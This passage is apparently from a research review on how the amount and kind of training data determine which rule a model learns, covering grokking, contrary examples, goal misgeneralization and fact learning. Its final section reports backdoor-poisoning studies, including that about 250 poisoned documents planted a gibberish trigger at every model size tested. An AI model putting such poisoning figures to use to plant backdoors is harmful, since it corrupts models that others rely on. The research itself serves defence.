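On the original data, most models followed Equal-Count and some followed Nested. With the almost-nested strings, all 100 models followed Equal-Count, so the true share of Nested runs under that recipe is probably below 3%. The strings changed which solution the runs reached without any contrary example. The almost-equal strings led more models to follow Nested, but this effect was weaker.

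Wang and Murfet then checked the mechanism by measuring the LLC of 15 of the original models on all three datasets. As the theory predicted, the almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the Nested models substantially and hardly affected that of the Equal-Count models. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count models, but the LLC fell in all the models, and fell most in the Nested ones. The gap between the two solutions still moved in favour of Nested, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes tiny changes.

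The changes were large. Almost-nested strings made up about 18% of the first modified training set, compared with about 0.5% of randomly generated strings. The added almost-equal strings made up about 36% of the second. *Patterning* therefore shows that well-chosen ambiguous examples can determine which rule a model learns, but not that a small number of them can. The experiment tested only one amount of each type, so it is unknown where any threshold lies. The results also do not prove that the LLC determines which rule is learned. Almost-nested strings require a Nested model to detect a violation that appears only in the last two symbols, and any theory in which models are less likely to learn harder rules would also predict fewer Nested models.

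A second experiment in the same paper produced a more gradual effect. The researchers trained a language model with 3 million parameters on ordinary text and changed how much the tokens associated with the induction circuit counted towards the loss. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It almost completely failed to form when these tokens had zero weight, and formed earlier and more strongly when they had two or four times their normal weight. Models with normal weighting typically had one attention head that did the copying, and sometimes two, while those with fourfold weighting often had three. Each setting had only four runs. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

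### Memorizing tasks or learning the general method

Other evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity comes from in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression problems and varied how many different problems the training data contained. Models trained on few problems memorized them, but models trained on many learned a method that also worked on new problems.

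Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the experiment and measured the LLC. Each task was a hidden list t of eight numbers. The model saw pairs (x, y) in which y was t·x plus some noise, and had to predict the next y. Every training sequence used one of M fixed tasks. Two solutions do well on such data:

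- The memorizing solution stores the M tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far.
- The general solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates t from the pairs alone and works for any task.

For any finite number of training tasks M, the memorizing solution can reach a lower training loss than the general solution, because the correct task is always one of those M. As M grows, the stored tasks fill the space of possible tasks more densely and this advantage shrinks. The memorizing solution also has to store more, so its local learning coefficient (LLC) should rise. Both changes favour the general solution.

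Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended up memorizing, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. The log odds predict this sequence if n stands for the amount of training so far. Early on, the LLC term dominates and favours the simpler solution, ridge regression. But the loss term grows faster with n, so the memorizing solution takes over once ln(n)/n falls below the difference in loss divided by the difference in LLC.

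The measured LLC of the memorizing models rose with the number of tasks, which is direct evidence that memorizing more can raise the LLC. It passed the LLC of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the temporary phase began. However, the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest the trained models may not have fully memorized the tasks.

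Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a quantitative model. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the model estimates the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. Their log odds of memorizing against generalizing after N training steps on D tasks are

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

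ΔL is the loss advantage of the memorizing predictor, and the last term is the difference in complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and taking the smallest file size, so this estimate is not an LLC. They fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of trained transformers.

Across 72 sets of results with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for linear regression. It also fitted some combinations of N and D that the researchers had not used to set its three parameters. They tested it only on inputs of the kind seen in training, and only on tasks where two predictors account for nearly all of the behaviour. The formula would need another term for tasks with a third plausible rule, as in the bracket experiments.

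Setting η to zero gives the training time at which memorizing overtakes the general method:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

N* grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the measured times largely followed this curve. With enough tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so ΔL approaches zero and N* can exceed the length of any practical training run. This may explain why Carroll and colleagues' models with many tasks never switched from ridge regression to memorizing, although Bayesian theory predicts that models should always end up memorizing. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. Carroll and colleagues list other possible causes, including limited network capacity, and leave the question open.

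Wider networks memorized more readily, and their fitted β was lower, which means a smaller penalty for complexity. A larger network may therefore need more tasks than a small one to learn a general solution.

These results look different from those on brackets. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, a single network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors, and the weights shift quickly but smoothly as the number of tasks passes the threshold. Carroll and colleagues' models with 182 and 256 tasks also ended up between the two solutions. So the dose-response curve can be steep even when individual runs do not fall into two clusters. Going from clear memorizing to clear generalizing also took a sizeable change in the data, with nearly three times as many tasks.

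### Does training follow the posterior?

All of these explanations assume that training tends to find solutions with high posterior probability. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, not a theorem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but describes its link to ordinary training as conjectural. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

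Early support came from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which estimated how often SGD arrived at particular functions (sets of answers to test inputs) and compared this with their posterior probability among networks that fit the training data perfectly. The two correlated well, and the paper treats the remaining differences as second-order effects. But when two rules have nearly equal posterior probability, a second-order effect could determine which one SGD learns.

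Later work has been more cautious about the claim that training samples from the posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) considers it a useful guide to intuition but probably false for real networks. SGD with the right kind of added noise would sample correctly in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled SGD as diffusion through a porous material and concluded that, with reasonable settings, its long-run distribution in a given area is close to a tempered posterior (one that gives the data more or less weight than usual), adjusted for which regions training can reach. A simple solution that training cannot reach from its starting point would then have no chance of being learned, whatever its LLC.

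*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared small image classifiers trained by gradient descent with the typical network among all those that classified the training images perfectly. The researchers restricted each weight to two values and estimated the typical network's test accuracy with a sampling method from statistical physics. With 30 images of handwritten digits to learn from, the typical network scored 28% to 31% and the trained ones 55% to 60%, depending on the design. With 600 images, the figures were 73% to 77% and 85% to 89%. The gap generally shrank as the data grew, though not at every step. This helps to reconcile earlier studies, since the one that found a large advantage for gradient descent used at most 32 training images, and one that found little or none used much larger sets. Even with 600 digit images, gradient descent did about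 12 to 14 percentage points better, so the volume of weight space does not account for everything that training does. The researchers did not test whether the gap closes in large networks with ordinary weights.

The theory also has difficulty explaining why models trained on the original bracket data split between Nested and Equal-Count. When two solutions have equal losses, the odds between them are roughly n raised to the power of the difference in LLC. For 200,000 training strings, a difference of just 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1, which would produce the same rule in practically every run. The split therefore means that either the two LLCs were almost exactly equal or the runs were not draws from that posterior. A tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight, would have milder odds. The theory may still predict the direction of a change, as it did for both modified bracket datasets,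 but it is a poor basis for forecasting exactly how many examples it takes to switch the rule.

### The order of learning as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that the choice of rule depends on the path that training takes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes gradient descent as moving between saddle points, places where the loss almost stops falling for a while. At each stage, the network approximates a solution that needs only a few hidden units (its internal computing elements), then moves on to one that needs more. Training therefore reaches simple rules first, regardless of how much of weight space they occupy.

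*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analysed networks that can compute only linear functions. These networks learn the components of a task from the largest to the smallest, and the randomness of SGD does not seem to change that order in these simplest cases. The random batches mainly affect how long each transition takes.

On this view, once a shortcut fits all the training data, the loss is close to zero and further training changes the model little. Contrary examples, which the shortcut gets wrong, keep the loss high enough for training to continue changing the model. Chou and Hoang explain their results on odd and even sums in much the same way.

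Much of the evidence fits both explanations. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, and scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. The networks could have relied on the simple feature because solutions that use it have a low LLC or because they learned it first.

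Grokking is easier to explain by the order of learning. If the memorized answers and the general rule have equal losses, the log odds favour the simpler one from the start, so the formula doesn't explain why a network would memorize first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not cover moves from a complex solution to a simpler one, and suggest that the smaller terms in the free energy might. But a network that memorizes faster than it learns the rule would memorize first and generalize later even without those terms.

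Results from Li and colleagues' bracket models also support an account based on the order of learning. Models that ended up with the Nested rule often settled on it long after they had mastered the training data, whereas Equal-Count could stabilize much earlier. Changing only the order of the examples or only the starting weights sometimes moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. This doesn't rule out the Bayesian account, because order and starting weights could both be sources of randomness in the draw from the posterior. A better test would put the contrary examples early in half of the runs and late in the other half. The posterior depends only on which examples are in the training set, so the Bayesian account predicts the same share of general-rule runs in both groups, while the learning-order account allows the shares to differ.

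In both accounts, which rule counts as simple depends on the network. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one-layer models never learned Nested. Adding weight decay made Equal-Count more common in models with one or three layers but made Nested more common in models with two. A curator therefore cannot tell which rule has the advantage by comparing descriptions of the rules, and a threshold measured in one network may be wrong for another.

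## Measuring how much data it takes: contrary examples, grokking and mixtures

Neither theory in the previous section predicts exactly how many examples it takes to change the rule, so a curator has to measure it. The usual experiment is a dose series, in which only the amount of one kind of example changes, as in the invented one with blue circles. In published series, the threshold has been as low as ten sentences and as high as about a third of all the training text.

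### Running a dose series

The threshold could lie almost anywhere, so the first series of runs should cover several orders of magnitude, for example 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. The run at 0% shows which rule the model follows without the examples, and the run at 100% shows whether it can learn the other rule at all.

New examples should replace old ones, so that the dataset stays the same size and every model trains for the same number of steps. If the curator adds examples instead, a higher dose may also mean longer training, which can by itself change the rule the model learns. The curator also has to decide whether to raise the dose with more distinct examples or more repeats of the same ones. Finding out whether the threshold is a share of the data or a fixed number of examples requires a second series on a larger or smaller dataset.

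With 20 seeds at each of six doses, the first series takes 120 runs. A common choice of curve to fit to the results is

p(d) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + (d₅₀/d)^h)

Here d is the dose, p₀ is the level of the behaviour at a dose of zero, p₁ is the level it approaches at high doses, d₅₀ is the dose that brings it halfway, and h sets the steepness. If the runs at each dose form two clusters, p should be the share of runs in the upper one. Going from 10% to 90% of the full effect takes an 81^(1/h)-fold increase in the dose:

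| Steepness h | Increase in dose from 10% to 90% of the effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold |
| 4 | 3-fold |
| 8 | 1.7-fold |

With h = 1, the effect at low doses is proportional to the dose, so it is a shift. A large h means the curve has a threshold. If the doses are a factor of ten apart and the effect rises from below 10% to above 90% between one dose and the next, the series shows only that h is at least about 1.9. A second series with closer doses around the threshold gives a better estimate.

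Plots of a dose series usually have a logarithmic dose axis, which can make a gradual shift look like a sudden switch. If a behaviour's rate is always five times the dose, doses of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% give rates of 0.05%, 0.5%, 5% and 50%. On a logarithmic dose axis, this curve looks flat and then rises steeply, although the rate is proportional to the dose throughout.

### Contrary sentences and RoBERTa

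In an early study that varied the number of contrary examples, *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, to sort sentences into two classes. Two rules fitted the training data. One used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other used a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features gave 20 tasks.

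The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with contrary examples that only the linguistic rule classifies correctly. With 10,000 training sentences, that meant 10, 30 or 100 contrary examples. The test sentences came from different templates. Scores ranged from −1 for a model that always followed the surface rule to 1 for one that always followed the linguistic rule.

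The researchers also varied how much text the model had read in pretraining, and this moved the threshold:

| Pretraining text | Share of contrary examples at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words (the published RoBERTa) | already partway at 0% |

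Most of the models with less pretraining could still learn the linguistic rule when the researchers fine-tuned them on data that only that rule fitted, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the four features. More pretraining mainly changed which feature the models preferred when both fitted the data. So the same ten sentences can be enough for one model and too few for another with the same design.

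Warstadt and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but the evidence for a switch is weaker than the term suggests. They ran 3,471 fine-tunings, but only nine for each combination of task, dose and amount of pretraining (three pretrained models at three learning rates), and only three for the published RoBERTa, which is a single model. The distributions that show the transition pool all 20 tasks, which differ a good deal. Even without contrary examples, most models ignored sentence length but strongly preferred to go by capitalization. Pooled scores can form two clusters simply because models have switched on some tasks and not on others.

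The capitalization results also show that contrary examples can remove one rule without establishing the intended one. In one task, the linguistic rule was whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, and the surface rule was whether it is in title case. The published RoBERTa needed ten contrary sentences to follow the linguistic rule, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped following the title-case rule but never adopted the linguistic one.

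### Randomly placed coins

A similar experiment comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns its reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In test levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which rules out a third possible goal, "go to the wall".

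The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and higher percentages reduced this further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) illustrates why a dose series needs such a baseline. After training with the coin always on the right, its agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels, only about 3.6 percentage points more than a program that just moved and jumped to the right. That small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. In the formula above, p₀ for this game is therefore well over 50%.

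The smallest non-zero share in that experiment was 2%, so the threshold could have been anywhere below it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested shares of contrary levels from 0.001% to 10% in three simpler maze games, with several seeds at each share (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). In one game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests, and collecting every key is a good strategy only when keys are scarce.

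With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until contrary levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% figure from CoinRun, applied as a general rule, would have been too low for the corner and key games.

The same paper gives a simple argument for why a small share of contrary levels may not remove the wrong goal. If rewards are scaled so that an agent can lose at most 1 in any level, and a share α of the levels are contrary, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can end with the corner-seeking agent whenever α is no larger than ε. The argument shows that the wrong goal can survive, but not that it will, since an agent that pursues the cheese does at least as well.

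Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in that level. A corner-seeking agent has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods present contrary levels more often than random sampling would. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1% of the levels supplied were contrary. The share of contrary examples in a dataset can therefore differ from the share the model trains on.

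How the contrary examples vary also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in another version of CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region in the corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Near the threshold, a single agent may pursue the cheese in some places and ignore it in others, even though averages over seeds rise steeply there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a fixed maze, agents trained with more contrary levels reached it in a larger share of positions.

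### Grokking and the size of the training set

The experiments above varied the amount of contrary data. The amount of ordinary data can also matter when a model can either memorize the training answers or learn a general method for working them out. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of problems generated by a formula. Some networks reached perfect accuracy on the training problems while doing no better than chance on new ones, then much later reached perfect accuracy on new problems too. This took longer with smaller training sets.

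A standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number. If that number is 113, there are 113² = 12,769 possible problems. The network is trained on some of them and tested on the rest.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation based on weight decay, which penalizes large weights. A network gives each possible answer a score called a logit and chooses the answer with the highest logit. Once a network gets every training problem right, it can still lower its loss by raising the logits of the correct answers, which makes it more confident in them. This generally takes larger weights, so it is worthwhile only if the loss falls by more than the weight penalty rises.

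Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms that compute an answer. One has memorized the training answers and the other does the addition. Both are right on every training problem, so the loss alone does not favour either. The sum of the loss and the penalty on weight size is lowest when most of the weight goes to the circuit that produces the larger logit for a given weight size, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

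If one more problem is added to the training set, the general addition circuit already gets it right and needs no change. The memorizing circuit probably gets it wrong, so it needs extra weight to store the new answer. As the training set grows, the memorizing circuit therefore needs more and more weight, while the general circuit needs the same amount. Memorizing takes less weight when the set is very small, but at some larger, critical dataset size the two circuits are equally efficient.

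Suppose, as an invented example, that weight decay gives the general circuit a penalty of 300 units and memorizing a penalty of 0.2 units per problem. The penalties are equal at 1,500 problems, which is the critical size. With 1,000 problems, the penalty for memorizing is 200 units and the model memorizes, but with 3,000 it is 600 units and the model uses the general circuit. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same.

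This comparison resembles the one based on free energy, but uses weight size instead of the local learning coefficient (LLC). Varma and colleagues explain the delay by adding that the general circuit is slower to learn. The network memorizes first, then gradually shifts weight to the general circuit, which is more efficient because it needs smaller weights. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, the delay disappeared when the researchers let both circuits develop at the same speed. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never took over.

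The researchers then measured how large the weights had to be to produce a given logit in real one-layer transformers. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained on random labels. To get nearly pure general circuits, they trained on large sets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the known method for modular addition. The required weight size rose with the number of training problems in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the general ones. It also varied widely between seeds, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some general ones.

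### Reversing grokking by removing data

If the account is right, removing data should undo grokking. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all 12,769 problems until it had learned the general method, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other problems fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The subset contained nothing new, so this differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material.

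The drop occurred over a narrow range of subset sizes, and, as predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect that range. The researchers also saw ungrokking on many of their other arithmetic and algebra tasks, and in most of them the strength of weight decay again made no difference.

Close to the critical size, a network might keep a mixture of both circuits and answer only some new problems correctly. The researchers looked for this outcome, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training problems, or 12% to 16% of the total. At least six runs clearly ended that way, including one at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalized fully. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for it but did not require it.

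These results look more like a steep shift than a jump between two states. In the ungrokking runs, the ratio of the general circuit's logit to the memorizing circuit's changed smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. Test accuracy depends on which logit is larger, so it changes over a much narrower range. Among networks with the same overall weight size, even accuracy rose smoothly with the number of problems.

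The threshold also depends on where training starts. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 problems ended at roughly 70% accuracy, while networks that had already learned the general method reached the same level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". Establishing a rule may take about twice as much data as keeping it, so a curator's dose series should start from the same model as the planned training run.

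A larger gap in the theory is that networks can also grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue instead in *Omnigrok* that training loss is low at any sufficiently large weight size but test loss is low only within a limited range, so a network that starts outside that range fits the training data first and generalizes later. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) report in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* that grokking also occurs in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no circuits in the usual sense. They suggest that it can arise in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution, which would make circuit efficiency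 one case of a more general trade-off.

### Mixing facts with web text

Arithmetic experiments train a model on a single task, whereas in pretraining each kind of data competes with the rest of the mixture for the model's capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies that gave each person's date and city of birth, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models from the open Pythia family on 32 billion tokens. They then measured the share of these details that the model could complete correctly.

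A model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, scored close to zero when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture. Its score began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies scored close to zero at 10%, 20% and 30%, then scored 80% when the share was 40%. When the researchers fixed the share and varied the model's size, the score also stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to over 60%. The same jumps appeared in the loss, so the all-or-nothing scoring does not cause them.

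When biographies made up 20% of the training data, longer training hardly helped. The smaller model still scored near zero after the researchers trained it 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. For shares above 40%, the training time needed to reach a given score was inversely proportional to the share of biographies. Below that, the time rose much faster as the share fell. At a share of 25%, reaching a score of 40% took more than double the time that even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

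Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by assuming that the model has a fixed capacity of M bits and that training uses them in whatever way lowers the average loss on the mixture most. If p is the chance that a random biography example concerns a particular fact, storing one more bit about that fact lowers this loss by r·p. Using the bit for web text instead lowers it by about (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1), because the loss on web text is roughly C + A·M^(−α). This reduction shrinks as M grows.

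As long as a bit is worth more on web text, the facts get no capacity at all. They start to get some when

r·p = (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1)

The score jumps because all the facts are equally common, so they all become worth storing at the same capacity. Any further capacity goes to them until the model has learned every one. According to the theory, the model learns none of the facts until its capacity reaches a critical value M₀, and has learned all of them by M₀ + H, where H is the total information in the facts. The jump is therefore sharp only when H is small compared with M₀.

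For small r, the equation gives a power law for the threshold frequency, meaning how common a single fact must be in the whole mixture before a model learns it:

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that made up 1% of the mixture, some of them much more common than others. For each model size, they looked for the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 1.152. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. Under the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer (10^1.152). Under the predicted exponent, it could learn facts about 19 times rarer.

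They found a similar pattern when they asked three published model families (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) questions about real facts, using views of the matching Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how common each fact is. Larger models in each family could answer questions about less popular subjects. The slope of this relationship differed between families, so a threshold law measured in one family may not hold for another.

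The equation also implies that discarding some facts can increase the number a model learns. If the biographies' share r of the mixture stays fixed, each one appears more often when there are fewer of them. A model with 410 million parameters scored near zero on the full set of 1.28 million biographies. The score rose to 24% when the researchers kept a quarter of them and to 40% when they kept 56%, but fell back to almost zero when they kept 62.5%. Adding about 80,000 biographies to a set of 720,000, at the same total share, therefore left the model learning almost none of them.

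These experiments show a threshold for learning something at all, whereas the contrary sentences changed which of two adequate rules a model followed. This may partly explain the difference in the amount of data needed. Ten sentences can be enough to make RoBERTa favour a rule it can already learn, but 320,000 unrelated biographies share no rule that would let a model store them using less capacity.

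### Rare tasks in larger models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, varied the amount of task data over a wider range, using tasks that do have a common rule. They trained models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks.

For each task, the researchers chose 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two tokens and had to predict a third that showed whether the first number was smaller. In the other task, it had to predict the token for the sum of the two numbers, modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. Half were used for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the order of the tokens or the rule for adding them.

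The dose ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. The lowest dose comes to about 5,000 examples over 50,000 batches. Larger models learned both tasks at lower doses than smaller ones. Only the larger models at the higher doses showed grokking on modular addition.

This brings grokking into a setting close to ordinary pretraining, but it doesn't directly test Varma and colleagues' account. Their critical size is a number of distinct problems, while Huang and colleagues kept that number at 5,000 and varied how often the problems appeared. An efficient general circuit may therefore be necessary for generalization but not enough if the model sees the task too rarely to build it.

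To explain the effect of size, the researchers analysed a simplified network that has room for N features and learns several tasks at once. It keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance for that task. Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and a rare one 1%. The common task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the rare task's most important feature has importance 1. The rare feature then has a utility of 0.01. Nine of the common task's features have a higher utility and the tenth has a lower one (0.99/100 = 0.0099), so the network learns the rare feature only if it has room for at least ten features. If the rare task makes up 0.5% of the data, the network needs room for 15.

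This ranking leads to the same kind of threshold as Gu and colleagues' capacity argument. In Huang and colleagues' account of training, a small network learns a little from each rare example, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before another rare example arrives. A large network soon learns the common tasks almost fully, so their updates become weak and the effects of rare examples can accumulate.

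One experiment kept the total number of comparison examples fixed and changed only their timing. The researchers inserted one example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Small gaps made almost no difference, but with large gaps the models learned the task less well. A plot of behaviour against the total amount of data doesn't show this effect.

They also measured how closely each update from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, using the neurons most involved in that task (1 means exactly aligned and 0 means unrelated). The average was close to 0 with a spread of 0.02 in the model with 1 billion parameters, and 0.10 with a spread of 0.09 in the one with 20 million, so ordinary text disturbed those neurons much more in the smaller model. This fits the explanation but does not show that the interference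 caused the smaller model's failure. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained for much longer than usual, and they present their explanation as one of several that may all be partly right.

### When a trial shows no effect

Gu and colleagues' smaller model scored near zero at four consecutive doses but learned some of the biographies at higher doses, so a null result applies only to the doses tested. Even at a tested dose, a behaviour that appears in none of 20 seeds could still appear in up to about 14% of runs.

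Extrapolating from a small model to a large one is just as risky. Developers often test data mixtures on small models because full-size trials cost too much. With the measured exponent of 1.152, a fact five times too rare for a model with 100 million parameters to learn would be common enough for one with 1 billion. A trial on the smaller model would show no effect, even though the larger model would learn the fact. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's score on a narrow kind of data may be almost useless for predicting a larger model's.

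A curator can raise the dose in the small model until the behaviour appears, then repeat the series at two or three larger sizes. The trend in these threshold doses gives an estimate of the threshold for the full-size model. A trial in which the behaviour never appeared cannot provide this estimate. The estimate is still an extrapolation, and the RoBERTa results show that a change in pretraining data can also move the threshold.

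Real datasets contain many kinds of material with different thresholds. As the dose or the model size increases, facts pass their thresholds at different points, so the average score rises smoothly. Gu and colleagues therefore expect jumps to be hard to see in such data, even when the model learns each fact abruptly. A curator who cares about one behaviour should measure it separately, because a smooth curve for the whole dataset does not show how close that behaviour is to its threshold.

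## How many poisoned documents it takes

Pretraining datasets differ in size by factors of ten or more, so it matters a lot whether a threshold is a share of the data or a fixed number of examples. The best evidence on this question comes from research on backdoors.

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, so under this assumption, a backdoor requires more poisoned documents as models grow. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number would be enough regardless of model size.

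The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, they measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish.

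The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
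| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The dose-response curve is steep. If fewer than 10% of runs succeed with 100 documents and more than 90% with 250, the steepness h is at least 4.8. The jump looks somewhat larger when measured in perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

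The experiment gives a less precise measure of how constant the number is. Including the runs with half the usual data, the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold difference, and the threshold was always between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. This rules out a threshold proportional to dataset size, or even to its square root, which would have risen more than sixfold. But the threshold could have doubled undetected. A logarithmic rise, as in the invented case with 20 contrary examples, would have been about 17%, far too small to detect with these three doses.

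### Larger models learn from fewer examples

In the main comparison, larger models were trained on larger datasets. If larger models learn more from each example, this could offset the dilution by clean text and keep the number of poisoned documents needed steady.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. In most families, the larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster from the same data, though the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues tested three behaviours and call the evidence for the one involving a backdoor inconclusive but suggestive. Their datasets were all the same size, so the results cannot show whether the number or the share of harmful examples matters.

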